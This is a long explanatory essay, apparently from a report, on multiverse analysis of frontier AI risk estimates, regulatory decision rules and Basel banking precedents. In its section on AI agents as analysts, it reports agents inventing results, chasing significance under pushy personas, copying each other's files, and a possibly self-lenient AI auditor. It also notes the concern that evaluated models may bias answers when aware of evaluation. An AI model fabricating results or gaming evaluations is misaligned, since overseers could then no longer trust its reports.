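The factor of ten applies to the increase, not the total. Suppose ransomware costs $1 million a year without AI. If one group's answers imply that AI adds $20,000 and the other's that it adds $200,000, the totals are $1.02 million and $1.2 million. This disagreement would matter far more for a limit on marginal risk than for a limit on absolute risk.

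The comparison covers only one scenario and nine people, and the factor of ten is the largest gap rather than a typical one. There is no record of the true increase, so the comparison can't show which group was closer. Experts might also disagree more about a catastrophe that has never happened than about ransomware, a common crime with statistics to start from.

The result still matters for the rest of SaferAI's work, because the other eight scenarios depend entirely on simulated experts. An analyst could treat the source of the values, human or simulated experts, as a modelling choice, though only the ransomware scenario currently has both.

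### What AI researchers and language models believe

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, without having to build a model. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Each answer in this range is one person's overall judgement, and respondents did not have to state the steps they had in mind or their assumptions about future safeguards, so the range is not a specification curve. Respondents may also have understood "disempowerment" differently, in which case part of the spread comes from their answering different questions. The range cannot be expressed in orders of magnitude because its lower end is zero. A respondent who wrote 0% may have meant "impossible" or "less than half a percent", a difference that is tiny on a linear scale but enormous on a logarithmic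 one.

Language models' answers vary much less than the researchers'. In figures from November 2026, the answers of 241 models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a spread of about 12 percentage points, compared with 70 for the researchers. If the models were independent experts, such close agreement would be a reason to trust a figure of around 10%.

But the models are not independent. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes articles about the survey and other public estimates of the same probability. Many models are also versions of one another, and some developers train new models on the output of older ones. Further training then tends to steer models away from extreme claims on disputed subjects. A model that answers 10% may only be repeating a typical figure from what people have written. Typical figures vary much less than individual opinions, just as average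 height varies less between school classes than height does between children.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If *n* answers have errors of the same size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With *n* = 241 and ρ = 0.1, this is about ten answers. With ρ = 0.5, it is about two. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for this question, but adding more models can't overcome it. At ρ = 0.5, even a million models would be worth only two independent answers.

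The narrow range also can't reveal an error that all the models share. Testing them on forecasts whose outcomes nobody knew when they were trained would show how often they are wrong together. But their errors might be correlated differently on a question about human extinction, because no outcome exists to correct the text they learned from.

Human experts also share errors. The researchers in the survey read many of the same papers, and people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to respond. But the wide range of their estimates at least shows how much they disagree. An analyst who replaced their estimates with those of language models in a multiverse analysis could get a much narrower curve without learning anything new about the risk.

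### The range the evidence supports

Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of a frontier AI risk estimate. Existing work varies one part of the analysis at a time. For example, the economist who surveyed 42 people about AI catastrophe varied the aggregation rule in one analysis and the treatment of time in another, and SaferAI's study compares two sources of values for one scenario. The spread across all defensible combinations of choices is therefore unknown and can only be inferred from other evidence.

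Given that evidence, it is unsurprising for defensible estimates of the same AI risk to differ by a factor of ten. In the economist's survey, different ways of combining the same answers produced estimates that differed by a factor of nearly twelve. In SaferAI's comparison, changing who supplied the values changed the estimated increase in risk by up to a similar factor. If an analyst varied both and the effects were independent, the estimates would differ by a factor of more than 100. The effects probably overlap somewhat, because the rule for combining experts' answers matters most when the experts disagree.

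Estimates for particular parts of a model, such as how often a rare event happens, could plausibly differ by a factor of 100 or more. In ASSURANCE, professional teams' estimates differed by that much for 4 of the 11 accidents, even after the teams had agreed on basic facts about the plant. The evidence that estimates of total risk differ this much is weaker. The individual-risk contours imply a difference of at least a factor of ten at some distances. The casualty figures imply a factor of 100, or only ten if one team is excluded.

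Estimates of AI risk could easily vary more than these. The chemical teams had a physical plant, its drawings, and decades of data on how often pipes and tanks fail. An analyst of AI risk may have no record of the harm, and attackers, unlike pipes and tanks, change their methods in response to defences. The safety of a new model may also depend on capabilities that testers have not yet discovered.

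It could also vary less. The large spreads in ASSURANCE partly reflect single outlying teams and some misunderstandings that a written estimand could have prevented. A probability also can't exceed 100%, which limits the spread when the risk is high. If one defensible estimate is 5%, no other can be more than 20 times as large, but if it is 1 in 10,000, another could be up to 10,000 times as large. Like the red-card study, these exercises sampled the choices that teams make, so their spreads may be larger or smaller than a multiverse's.

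## Reading the spread against a limit

A tenfold spread in risk estimates matters little if the limit is far above all of them, but makes it unclear whether the risk exceeds the limit if the limit falls among them. Someone judging a developer's estimate therefore needs to know whether and where the limit crosses the curve, and where that estimate lies on the curve.

### Four ways to read a curve

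Suppose the developer in the worked example uses four scenarios, the trimmed mean and independent steps, and reports an absolute risk of 36 catastrophes per million years, below the limit of 100. A reader should compare this estimate with the 18 estimates of absolute risk.

The *share of specifications under the limit* is 8 of 18. It measures how much opportunity an analyst has to reach a passing figure with assumptions others would accept. As in the earlier examples, it is not the probability that the model complies.

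The *rank* of the reported figure is fifth-lowest of 18. A low rank means that the developer's choices, taken together, lean towards low estimates.

Treating the steps as dependent raises the figure to 1,066 and moves it across the limit. The *fewest changes* needed to reverse the verdict is therefore one, and because that change is reasonable, the verdict is fragile.

The *deciding choice* is the one that, if resolved, would do most to settle the verdict. Here it is whether to treat the steps as independent. Seven of the nine remaining specifications pass if the steps are independent, but only one passes if they are dependent. A regulator that can pay for only one study should commission it on that question.

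These readings can conflict, as three possible reports from the same curve show:

| Reported figure | Assumptions | Rank of 18 | Fewest changes to exceed the limit | Choices that can do so alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | One scenario, geometric mean, independent steps | Lowest | 2 | None |
| 36 | Four scenarios, trimmed mean, independent steps | 5th-lowest | 1 | Aggregation, steps |
| 72 | One scenario, geometric mean, dependent steps | 8th-lowest | 1 | Aggregation, scenario set |

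The lowest estimate looks the most suspicious by its rank in the spread, but the most robust by the number of analytic choices that would have to change to push it over the limit. It stays under the limit after any single change only because every choice behind it already lowers the estimate. A reader who looked only at the number of changes would reward a developer for choosing the lowest option each time.

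### Why a low rank does not show intent

A low rank shows that the developer could have reported a higher figure, but not that it calculated one and rejected it. Suppose a reader believes that 20% of developers pick a specification in order to pass, and that the others pick blindly from the 18. All of the first group pass, and so do 8/18 of the second. Among developers with passing figures, the share that picked deliberately is then

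0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 8/18) = 36%

The reader should be more suspicious than before, but most developers with a passing figure are still honest. If the honest ones have good reason to think the steps are independent, 7/9 of them pass, and the share of passing developers who are dishonest drops to 24%.

A high rank doesn't clear a developer either, because one that wants to pass doesn't need to report the lowest figure. A figure of 72 passes just as 2.4 does, and it attracts less attention. A change of method between releases would be stronger evidence of intent, particularly if the new model would have failed under the old method and no new evidence supports the switch.

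### When the whole curve is on one side of the limit

If every estimate is under the limit, no choice on the list affects the verdict, so the developer can't have passed by choosing among those options. An error that all the specifications share could still reverse the verdict. The limit divided by the highest estimate gives a useful margin for such errors. If the limit is 100 and the highest estimate is 40, the verdict holds despite any shared error smaller than a factor of 2.5. That is a thin margin for a forecast of how many attacks criminals will attempt, and adding missing scenarios would usually reduce it.

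If every estimate is over the limit, a developer that reports a passing figure must have used an option that is not on the analyst's list. The reader needs to know which one. If the option is defensible, the analyst adds it and the curve then crosses the limit; otherwise, the model fails. Including missing scenarios can't bring an absolute estimate under the limit, because they only add risk, but the estimates could all be over it because a shared input is too high.

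A curve above the limit also shows how much safer the model has to become. The lowest estimate divided by the limit is the factor by which risk must fall to pass under at least one specification, and the highest estimate divided by the limit is the factor needed to pass under all of them. This assumes that new safeguards reduce every estimate by the same factor.

### When the curve crosses the limit

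The regulator then needs a rule for turning many estimates into one decision, and there are four main candidates.

The regulator could apply the limit to an **upper percentile**, requiring at least 90% of the specifications to pass. With 18 estimates, 17 would have to be under the limit. The 17th lowest is 6,403, so the developer would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 64. It could also fund research. If a study showed that the steps were independent, nine specifications would remain, and reducing the risk by a factor of 4.3 would bring all of them under the limit. The rule gives the developer a reason to resolve the dispute instead of exploiting it. It also fits the point in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that limits may call for upper-bound estimates. But the percentile depends on how many specifications the analyst lists, so adding several similar low ones makes the rule easier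 to pass. Requiring every specification to pass avoids this but lets a single extreme one block a release.

A safety margin on the developer's own figure is a weaker form of the same idea. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the European code of practice requires a margin to cover changes after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that fail, but developers often leave it out. A tenfold margin would lower the limit in the example from 100 to 10. Three of the 18 specifications would still pass, so a developer free to choose its specification could report one of those. The margin works better if the regulator applies it to the whole curve.

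**A weighted average.** Bayesian model averaging gives each model *k* a weight according to how well it predicted what has happened so far:

weight*ₖ* ∝ initial weight*ₖ* × probability that model *k* gave to the evidence

The estimate is then the weighted average of the models' estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that in weather forecasting this method gives well-calibrated probabilities and narrower intervals than the unweighted set of models. But forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, while years without a catastrophe can do little to separate risk models. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other at 0.001%. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the weight of the 1% model falls only from 50% to 43%. The average is still about 0.43% a year, or 43 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.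 The 1% model's weight would have to fall below 0.9% to bring the average under the limit. So when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the average mostly reflects how much weight somebody gave the highest ones. Past decades are also poor evidence about attackers who have a new AI model.

The regulator could fix the deciding choice by rule, for example by requiring developers to treat the steps as dependent unless they can show otherwise. Such a rule takes the choice away from the developer and makes different companies' figures comparable. Rules suit choices about what to measure, such as the baseline, because the regulator is entitled to decide what its own limit means. They are riskier for questions of fact, because a mistaken rule gives every developer the same error. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that thresholds fixed in advance will probably need simpler and more repeatable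 models than exploratory work does.

The regulator could decide that the estimates are too uncertain to support a yes-or-no test, drop the numerical limit, and use capability thresholds instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. But it also finds that developers apply capability thresholds inconsistently. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards. People would still disagree about how likely the harm is, but without a number, outsiders would have more trouble seeing where they disagree.

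A regulator could combine these rules by fixing the choices that define the question, taking an upper percentile across the disputes that remain, and averaging only across models with a record of past predictions. If the curve still covers several orders of magnitude on both sides of the limit, the regulator should not decide the release on the estimate alone. The regulator should announce the rule before anyone sees the curve, because the choice of rule can reverse the verdict, as it did between the median and the mean of the 54 estimates.

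### Disagreeing about the total but agreeing about safeguards

Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* largely agreed that the field should expect to use many risk models instead of one. One reason is that different questions need different models. Judging whether a system has crossed a limit requires a model that is clear about what happens near the limit, while choosing between safeguards requires one that accurately describes how each safeguard interrupts an attack.

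The other reason is uncertainty. The paper recommends an ensemble, a set of models with somewhat different structures or inputs, and compares it with practice in climate science and the study of epidemics. Users can be more confident in a result that the models agree on, although models that share inputs may also share errors. When the models disagree, the analyst can find out which assumptions matter most.

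The paper also suggests that agreement about what to do may matter more than accuracy about the total. Two multiplicative models can easily give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. Suppose one model estimates damage of $2 million a year and another $200 million, only because they assume different numbers of attackers. A safeguard that halves the success rate halves the damage in both models, and one that lowers the success rate by a fifth cuts it by a fifth in both, so the number of attackers doesn't affect the ranking.

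The ranking of safeguards can change if the models differ in structure. A filter that stops an AI system from writing phishing emails prevents most attacks in a model where phishing is the only way into a network. It prevents far fewer in a model where attackers can exploit software flaws instead, and a safeguard that acts later in the attack may then rank higher.

Even when the estimates rank the safeguards the same way, some decisions remain open. If the better safeguard costs $5 million a year and saves $1 million under the lower estimate but $100 million under the higher one, it ranks first under both estimates and is worth buying only under the higher one. The ranking also doesn't show whether the AI model is safe enough to release with the best safeguard in place.

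### A test from bank regulation

Regulators have already exposed a spread of this kind in banking. Banks must fund part of their assets with capital, such as shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. International rules let large banks estimate these risks with their own models, so a bank with a lower estimate needed less capital. An AI developer has a similar incentive to produce a low estimate when it assesses its own model against a risk limit.

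The Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors that writes these rules, had banks assess identical hypothetical portfolios, so any differences came from the banks' methods or their supervisors' rules, not from what the banks owned. The committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (January 2013) reported the results of the first such exercise, in which fifteen banks assessed market risk, the risk of losses when prices move.

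The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on credit risk (July 2013), the risk that borrowers do not repay, compared 32 banks. The banks ranked borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how risky each one was. The Committee estimated how far these differences would move a 10% capital ratio if they applied to each bank's actual loans to governments, banks and companies. The ratio would stay within one percentage point of 10% for 22 of the 32 banks, but could be off by as much as two points for the outliers. Two banks with the same assets and capital could then report 8% and 12%, because the first counted 1.5 times as much risk as the second.

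The Basel Committee's second market-risk exercise, reported in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (December 2013), included 17 banks. For the broadest portfolio, their required capital ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, a factor of about three. Supervisors apply a multiplier to the models' results that varies between banks, but using the same multiplier for every bank left this range unchanged. The Committee then recalculated one common risk measure with three choices fixed for every bank: how many years of data to use, whether to scale up results from a shorter period, and how to calculate the percentile. This reduced the variation by about a third. The remaining variation came from differences in the gains and losses the banks had calculated for the same portfolios.

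### What changed after publication

The Committee published the variation without judging which models were right or how much variation was acceptable. In July 2013 its chairman, Stefan Ingves, said that supervisors and banks were already using banks' relative positions to improve consistency, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013). Banks had repeated some of the earlier market-risk portfolios in June, so the December report allows a rough check of whether consistency had improved. On the two main measures, the results generally varied about as much as before, and for shares and commodities they typically varied more, possibly because those markets had become more volatile. A newer measure of credit losses on traded assets varied less, which the Committee thought might reflect maturing practice. The repeat came only five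 months after the first report, too soon for most banks to have rebuilt a model.

The larger response came in December 2017 with the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III*, which cited studies that had found "an unacceptably wide variation" in risk-weighted assets that differences in the banks' portfolios could not fully explain. The Committee set an output floor, which requires a bank using its own models to count total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard calculation set by supervisors. If the standard calculation gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to count €72.5 billion. The Committee also banned internal models for shareholdings and for operational risk, which includes fraud and fines, and restricted them for loans to large companies and other banks.

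This took a long time. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* called the floor perhaps the most contentious part of the package and reported that disagreement over its level caused a year's delay. The 2017 timetable raised the floor in stages, from 50% in 2022 to 72.5% in 2027. In December 2025, Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* reported that the United Kingdom intended to implement the package by January 2027, about 14 years after the first exercise, with the rules on internal models for market risk following a year later.

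Publication was also only one cause of the reform. The financial crisis had exposed weaknesses in the rules, other researchers had questioned banks' risk weights before the Committee did, and an older floor existed, though countries applied it inconsistently. The Committee could use the published spread as evidence for reform, and it could act on that evidence because it had authority over the rules.

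The 2017 document says that incentives exist to minimise risk weights when models set capital requirements. That gives banks a motive to choose their models strategically, but the exercises don't show that they did, because an honest bank could also produce a low estimate. A stronger test would check whether banks short of capital gave lower estimates than other banks for the same borrowers, or whether borrowers defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. The Committee restricted the models without first proving intent. An AI regulator could do the same, since a rule that removes the opportunity to choose models strategically works whether or not anyone was doing so.

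The output floor would be harder to copy because it needs a standard calculation whose inputs the developer doesn't control, and AI doesn't have one yet. The December 2013 report found that, for one group of complex products, the measure used to set a minimum varied more than any other because the banks had calculated it from their own estimates. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* describes a similar weakness in a rule that depended on whether banks intended to trade an asset, a subjective test that supervisors found hard to police. Also, where estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 instead of three, the regulator's formula would determine the result in almost every case under a 72.5% floor.

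### Objections to publishing the spread

Quantifying AI risk can still be worthwhile when the curve is wide. The disagreement existed before anyone plotted it, and a developer that calls the risk "moderate" has to make many of the same assumptions without stating them. The Basel Committee removed internal models where it thought they could not work reliably and kept them, with limits, elsewhere. An AI regulator could likewise use estimates of ransomware damage, for which some loss data exist, but refuse to base a release decision on an estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe. People who conclude from a wide curve that nobody should quantify AI risk at all are right about the cases in which defensible estimates fall far on both sides of the limit and no available evidence can narrow them.

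A second worry is that a developer can point to any figure in the range and say that independent analysts consider it defensible. This objection succeeds if the regulator has no decision rule, because then the developer only needs a figure somewhere on the curve. Under an upper-percentile rule, the verdict depends on the other specifications, so the position of the developer's own figure no longer matters. Publication also means that the developer has to defend specific choices, such as treating the steps as independent, and someone with evidence about attackers can respond.

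The curve may also exaggerate how much experts disagree. Its ends combine the most extreme option for every choice, and perhaps no analyst holds that combination of views. The banking exercises give this objection some support. Banks' results varied less for diversified portfolios than for some single positions, because differences partly offset one another. Differences in the banks' assets, rather than in their modelling, also explained up to three quarters of the variation in their average credit risk weights.

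A reader needs all the possible specifications to see whether a developer could get its estimate under a limit by choosing among them, but only the ones experts would pick to see what experts believe. An analyst can show both by asking several independent teams to pick a specification before they see any results, then marking their picks on the curve. If the picks cluster in the middle and the developer's estimate is far below them, the developer has more to explain than its rank alone would suggest.

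## Who should build the analysis, and how it can be manipulated

A developer that can choose a favourable estimate can also choose a favourable set of specifications. The second choice is harder to spot, because a curve with many points looks complete. With the absolute baseline, the worked example has 18 specifications, eight of which fall under the limit of 100 catastrophes per million years. Suppose again that the developer reports the estimate of 36.

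| What the developer does | Specifications | Under the limit | Highest estimate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 8 (44%) | 5,270 |
| Leaves out dependent steps and the arithmetic mean | 6 | 6 (100%) | 30 |
| Adds 82 near-copies of its own specification | 100 | 90 (90%) | 5,270 |
| Adds two extreme values for the number of attempts | 54 | 26 (48%) | 53 billion |
| Treats independent steps as a fixed part of the model | 9 | 7 (78%) | 178 |

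### How the list can mislead

The simplest way to manipulate the analysis is to leave out the options that give high estimates. Without dependent steps and the arithmetic mean, the model passes under all six remaining specifications, and the developer can truthfully announce that it passes under every specification considered. The plot doesn't show the omission, so a reader can detect it only by comparing the list of options with someone else's, such as the options in published risk models. For instance, the reader would notice that the arithmetic mean is missing, because Murray and colleagues' way of pooling experts amounts to using it.

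A developer that can't keep high estimates off the list can add low ones to outnumber them. Suppose it reruns its own specification with success rates per step close to 30%, such as 29.9% and 30.1%, and calls the reruns robustness checks. Two reruns raise the share of estimates under the limit from 44% to 50%, and 12 raise it to 67%. With 82, the share reaches 90%, enough to satisfy a rule that nine specifications in ten must pass. The reruns don't change the range of estimates, so a high share of passes alongside high estimates is a reason to look for padding. The dots in the lower panel of the specification curve would also cluster on one combination of options.

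A regulator can make padding harder by requiring the developer to combine every option with every other one. Copying only the geometric mean could then never raise the share of specifications that pass above two thirds, because two of the six specifications that use it fail, and each copy repeats those failures. The developer could still get around this by copying the independent steps as well.

Analysts can group copies by idea and give each group the weight of one option. This is safer than merging specifications with nearly equal results, which can delete a real alternative. For example, two of the 18 estimates are about 72, but one uses a single scenario, the geometric mean and dependent steps, while the other uses four scenarios with an allowance, the trimmed mean and independent steps.

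A developer that expects to fail may prefer a range so wide that the regulator stops relying on numerical estimates. In the example, the developer could add two values for the number of attempts, one attempt per thousand years and 10,000 attempts per year. The highest estimate would then be 53 billion times the lowest, although the share under the limit would hardly change. A reader can detect this by recomputing the range with each option removed in turn. If most of the width comes from one or two options that no independent analyst would pick, the range is a poor measure of real disagreement. A company's opponents can also add extreme options when a single failing specification is enough to block a release.

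The hardest manipulation to detect is fixing a decisive choice before the analysis starts. If the developer presents the assumption that steps are independent as part of the model, the lower panel of the specification-curve plot has no row for that choice, so no option appears to be missing. Research in finance suggests that such decisive choices are fairly common. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate the main results of 324 papers. Of the 306 that claimed an effect in a particular direction, 50 depended heavily on a single choice. In each of those 50, the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in no more than a tenth under another. The median paper involved 26 choices, but the median multiverse varied only six, so even a careful analysis holds most choices fixed.

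The developer should therefore list everything it held fixed, give a reason for each, and run each alternative once. With twenty fixed choices and two alternatives to each, that takes 40 extra runs, whereas running every combination would take about 3.5 billion. Changing one choice at a time misses effects that appear only when several change together, but it would reveal a choice with as large an effect as the one about the steps. Some of the fixed choices in a risk model are made well before any calculation, such as whom the developer invited to the expert panel and how it worded the questions.

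### Safeguards and their costs

Registration means the developer files its estimand, choices, options and reasons with a regulator before it computes any result. For a risk model, filing just before the final calculation is often too late. A developer that already has the experts' answers and the test scores can work out roughly what estimate each option will produce, so it should file before collecting them. A plan filed this early may lack a route to harm that the experts later point out. The developer can add the route in an amendment, as long as it dates and explains the change and shows the curve both with and without it.

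A company that releases models every few months could register one list and reuse it, which would save work and make any later change visible. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' safety commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a weakened commitment from a legitimate adaptation.

Registration doesn't help if the list of options was biased from the start, so outsiders should be able to add to it. But this quickly creates more work. One extra option for each of the three choices behind the 18 specifications would raise the total to 48 (4 × 4 × 3). If the new options need fresh expert judgements, the added work falls on the experts, who spent up to a month each on the ransomware scenario. Outsiders can also have motives of their own, so their options should pass the same tests as the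 developer's, somebody other than the developer should apply those tests, and the list should close before anyone sees a result.

Published code and inputs let readers restore an option without asking permission. In the finance study, Gao and Xiao reproduced 15 of 18 main estimates (83%) when their agents found the original data or code, compared with 39% when the agents found neither. The gap is large, although 18 papers is a small sample and authors who share their files may also be more careful.

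Some inputs to a risk model could help an attacker. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* supported publishing broader findings while sharing detailed scenarios and values only with trusted technical bodies. They suggested that a model's structure may often be more useful to others than its raw values, which are more sensitive and apply less well in other settings.

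A multiplicative model suits this arrangement. Suppose the developer publishes its total of 36 and the factor by which each alternative would multiply it, such as 29.6 for treating the steps as dependent and 6 for using the arithmetic mean. Readers can then rebuild the whole curve without learning which step of the attack is easiest. They can't check the 36, so a body with access to the inputs has to do that. The same body should decide what is too hazardous to publish, because a developer could cite hazard as an excuse to hide an embarrassing option.

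A company that discloses a danger before it has a remedy also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The workshop participants suggested a safe harbour, a legal protection for disclosure in good faith. The protection should cover the act of disclosing but not the harm itself, so that companies still have an incentive to reduce the danger.

Some workshop participants thought that developers should build at least a baseline risk model, which external evaluators should then check, challenge or extend with independent information. This division makes sense because the developer knows its system best and the evaluators have no product to defend. But external evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. The workshop paper warns against one organisation providing services to a developer and later auditing it, and proposes research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a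 developer from picking a lenient one.

Independent teams are hard to set up because few people understand both the attacks and the AI systems, and because the teams need access to confidential tests. Companies commit to little independent review, even by their own staff. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve company safety frameworks they scored a zero on involving internal auditors.

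If several teams build models, someone also has to compare them. The workshop participants saw the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which synthesises independently developed models, as an attractive precedent. They added that its reliance on consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that want low estimates, and AI developers would have similar reasons to press for low figures.

### AI agents as analysts

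Until recently, the work of building a multiverse analysis limited how often researchers did it. In 2026, several researchers gave this work to AI agents (language models that write and run their own analysis code). Using agents makes it easier to check results independently, but also to produce many results and report only one.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a many-analysts study with AI agents instead of people. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and made all the other choices itself. The three datasets were the red-card data that 29 human teams had analysed, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Combining these with four language models and five personas produced 4,946 runs.

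The personas were five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. The fourth asked the agent to look for supporting specifications within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged it to search for a significant result. An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

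The agents' conclusions varied widely, and on the election surveys even the accepted runs differed on the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the persona encouraged to search for significance than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. Changing the language model made a substantial difference for the red cards and the programming trial, but a smaller one for the surveys.

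The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive persona and 23% of the neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of the runs by its own model and 48% of those by another, and the study can't show whether its own model did better work or the auditor was more lenient toward it.

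An auditor that checks one run at a time also can't detect selection among valid runs. Suppose one valid run in ten puts a model under the limit. A developer that commissions 20 independent runs has an 88% chance of getting at least one that puts the model under the limit, and the auditor may find nothing wrong with that run.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. The agents' results differed because of ordinary choices, such as whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of results. Seeing the five top-rated reports made many agents converge, but largely because they copied the reports' methods. In trial runs where agents were not isolated from one another, they found and copied each other's files. Independent teams, whether human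 or AI, should therefore submit their choices before they see anyone else's.

Because many of the 150 agents repeated the same analyses, Gao and Xiao next had one agent list the options for a study and another decide which were valid. They applied this method to ten published studies and produced 1,755 specifications, at a median cost of $56 per study. One set of 108 specifications still contained only 96 distinct estimates, but removing the repeats only lowered the share that agreed with the direction of the published result from 22% to 21%.

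Their larger study of 324 finance papers uses a similar division of labour, with several rules to stop agents from choosing by result:

- An agent selects the estimate to test from the way the paper presents its findings, before any agent runs an alternative.
- The agents that rebuild and review the data may not calculate the effect under study.
- A separate agent rates every option against written criteria and holds the paper's own options to the same standard.
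- That agent also fixes the statistical test before anyone estimates an alternative.
- No agent may check its own work or read other researchers' critiques of the paper.

The agent that rated the options judged 21% of them invalid, sometimes including the paper's own. Gao and Xiao therefore ran a companion analysis that restored the paper's own options. Among the 251 claims that had one, the average share of specifications supporting the claim rose from 23% to 26%. A developer could likewise publish a companion curve that restores the options it rejected, so readers could see whether the rejections affected the verdict.

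On average, 25% of the specifications for each finance claim kept the published direction and statistical significance, using a lenient threshold of 0.10. This doesn't mean that three quarters of the findings are false, because the agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, often with data they had to rebuild, and some of their own errors probably remain. Among the claims they did reproduce, the average was 41%.

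Support also fell as specifications departed further from the authors' choices. Among reproduced claims, 81% held under the authors' own specification. On average, a claim held under 64% of specifications with one choice changed and 47% of those with three or more changed. This pattern would appear if authors picked favourable specifications, but also if they knew their subject better than the agents did. The same two explanations are possible when a developer's estimate passes but most estimates from similar specifications fail.

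### When the inputs are judgements

The agents in these studies worked from data, so an auditor could compare a reported number with the output of the code. If an agent instead uses judgement to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, there is no such output to check, and an auditor would struggle to tell whether the agent had made the number up.

Instructions might also matter more for simulated experts, because data limit how far an agent can push an estimate, but nothing comparable limits a simulated expert whose instructions emphasise how often attackers fail. None of the three studies tested this, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bertran and colleagues want analysts to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. A developer that uses simulated experts should do the same and report how many runs it made. If a full multiverse of a risk model cost about as much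 as one of the ten assessments, a developer could run 100 multiverses for $5,600 and submit the most favourable one.

The rules against choosing by result would also need to change. The nearest equivalent to banning agents from calculating the effect is to hide the experts' answers from whoever decides how to combine them. This would protect less than the ban does in finance, because the effect of each averaging rule is predictable even without seeing the answers.

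The agents may also come from the developer whose model is being assessed. Anthropic's Claude models did much or all of the work in the three studies. If Anthropic used them to estimate the risk from its next model, it would control both the analyst and the subject. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this problem epistemic circularity, because the tools that produce the estimate derive from the same architectures as the systems they assess. It warns that these systems may give more biased answers as they become more capable and more aware that they are part of an evaluation.

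A model family's default choices can distort the result even when nobody intends to mislead. When Gao and Xiao repeated the stock-market test with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points a year, down from 10.7. Anyone could have reported a wide or a narrow spread from the same data by choosing which company's agents to use.

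Using agents from several companies, and showing results from the assessed developer's agents separately, would reduce this problem but would not remove blind spots that the agents share. In Gao and Xiao's test, all 150 Claude agents estimated trends with the same kind of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen in the study the test was based on. The wording of the instructions may have contributed to this. People should therefore add options to the agents' list. A regulator could also run the agents itself so that the developer can't select among runs.

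### What current rules require

The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice that AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories commit to modelling each systemic risk with state-of-the-art methods and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", and developers decide how many scenarios are appropriate. A company can therefore comply without calculating a number or a range.

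Some of the code's duties come close to requiring sensitivity analysis. Before release, or shortly afterwards in some cases, the company must give the European AI Office a report that explains its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model. The report must also justify the company's safety margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If the risk is acceptable only when the steps of an attack are assumed to be independent, the company could hardly meet that last duty honestly without saying so. But these provisions do not require the company to recompute the risk under other assumptions or to list the options it rejected.

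The code also requires a log of changes whenever a company updates its framework or its report on a particular model. But a new model can have a new report, so the log might not show a switch of method between models unless the framework describes the method. The AI Office sees the reports with no redactions except those required by national security law, while the public may see only summaries. Following the code is voluntary, but companies must still meet the obligations in the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

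California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised in its framework to publish a full specification curve would therefore take on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids.

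New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). It requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms and report critical safety incidents, according to the summary in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Neither that summary nor Stelling and colleagues' account of the California law mentions a duty to publish a range of estimates or test them under other assumptions. An audit law such as Illinois's can add an outside check, but an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own framework would have no reason to look for options the framework left out.
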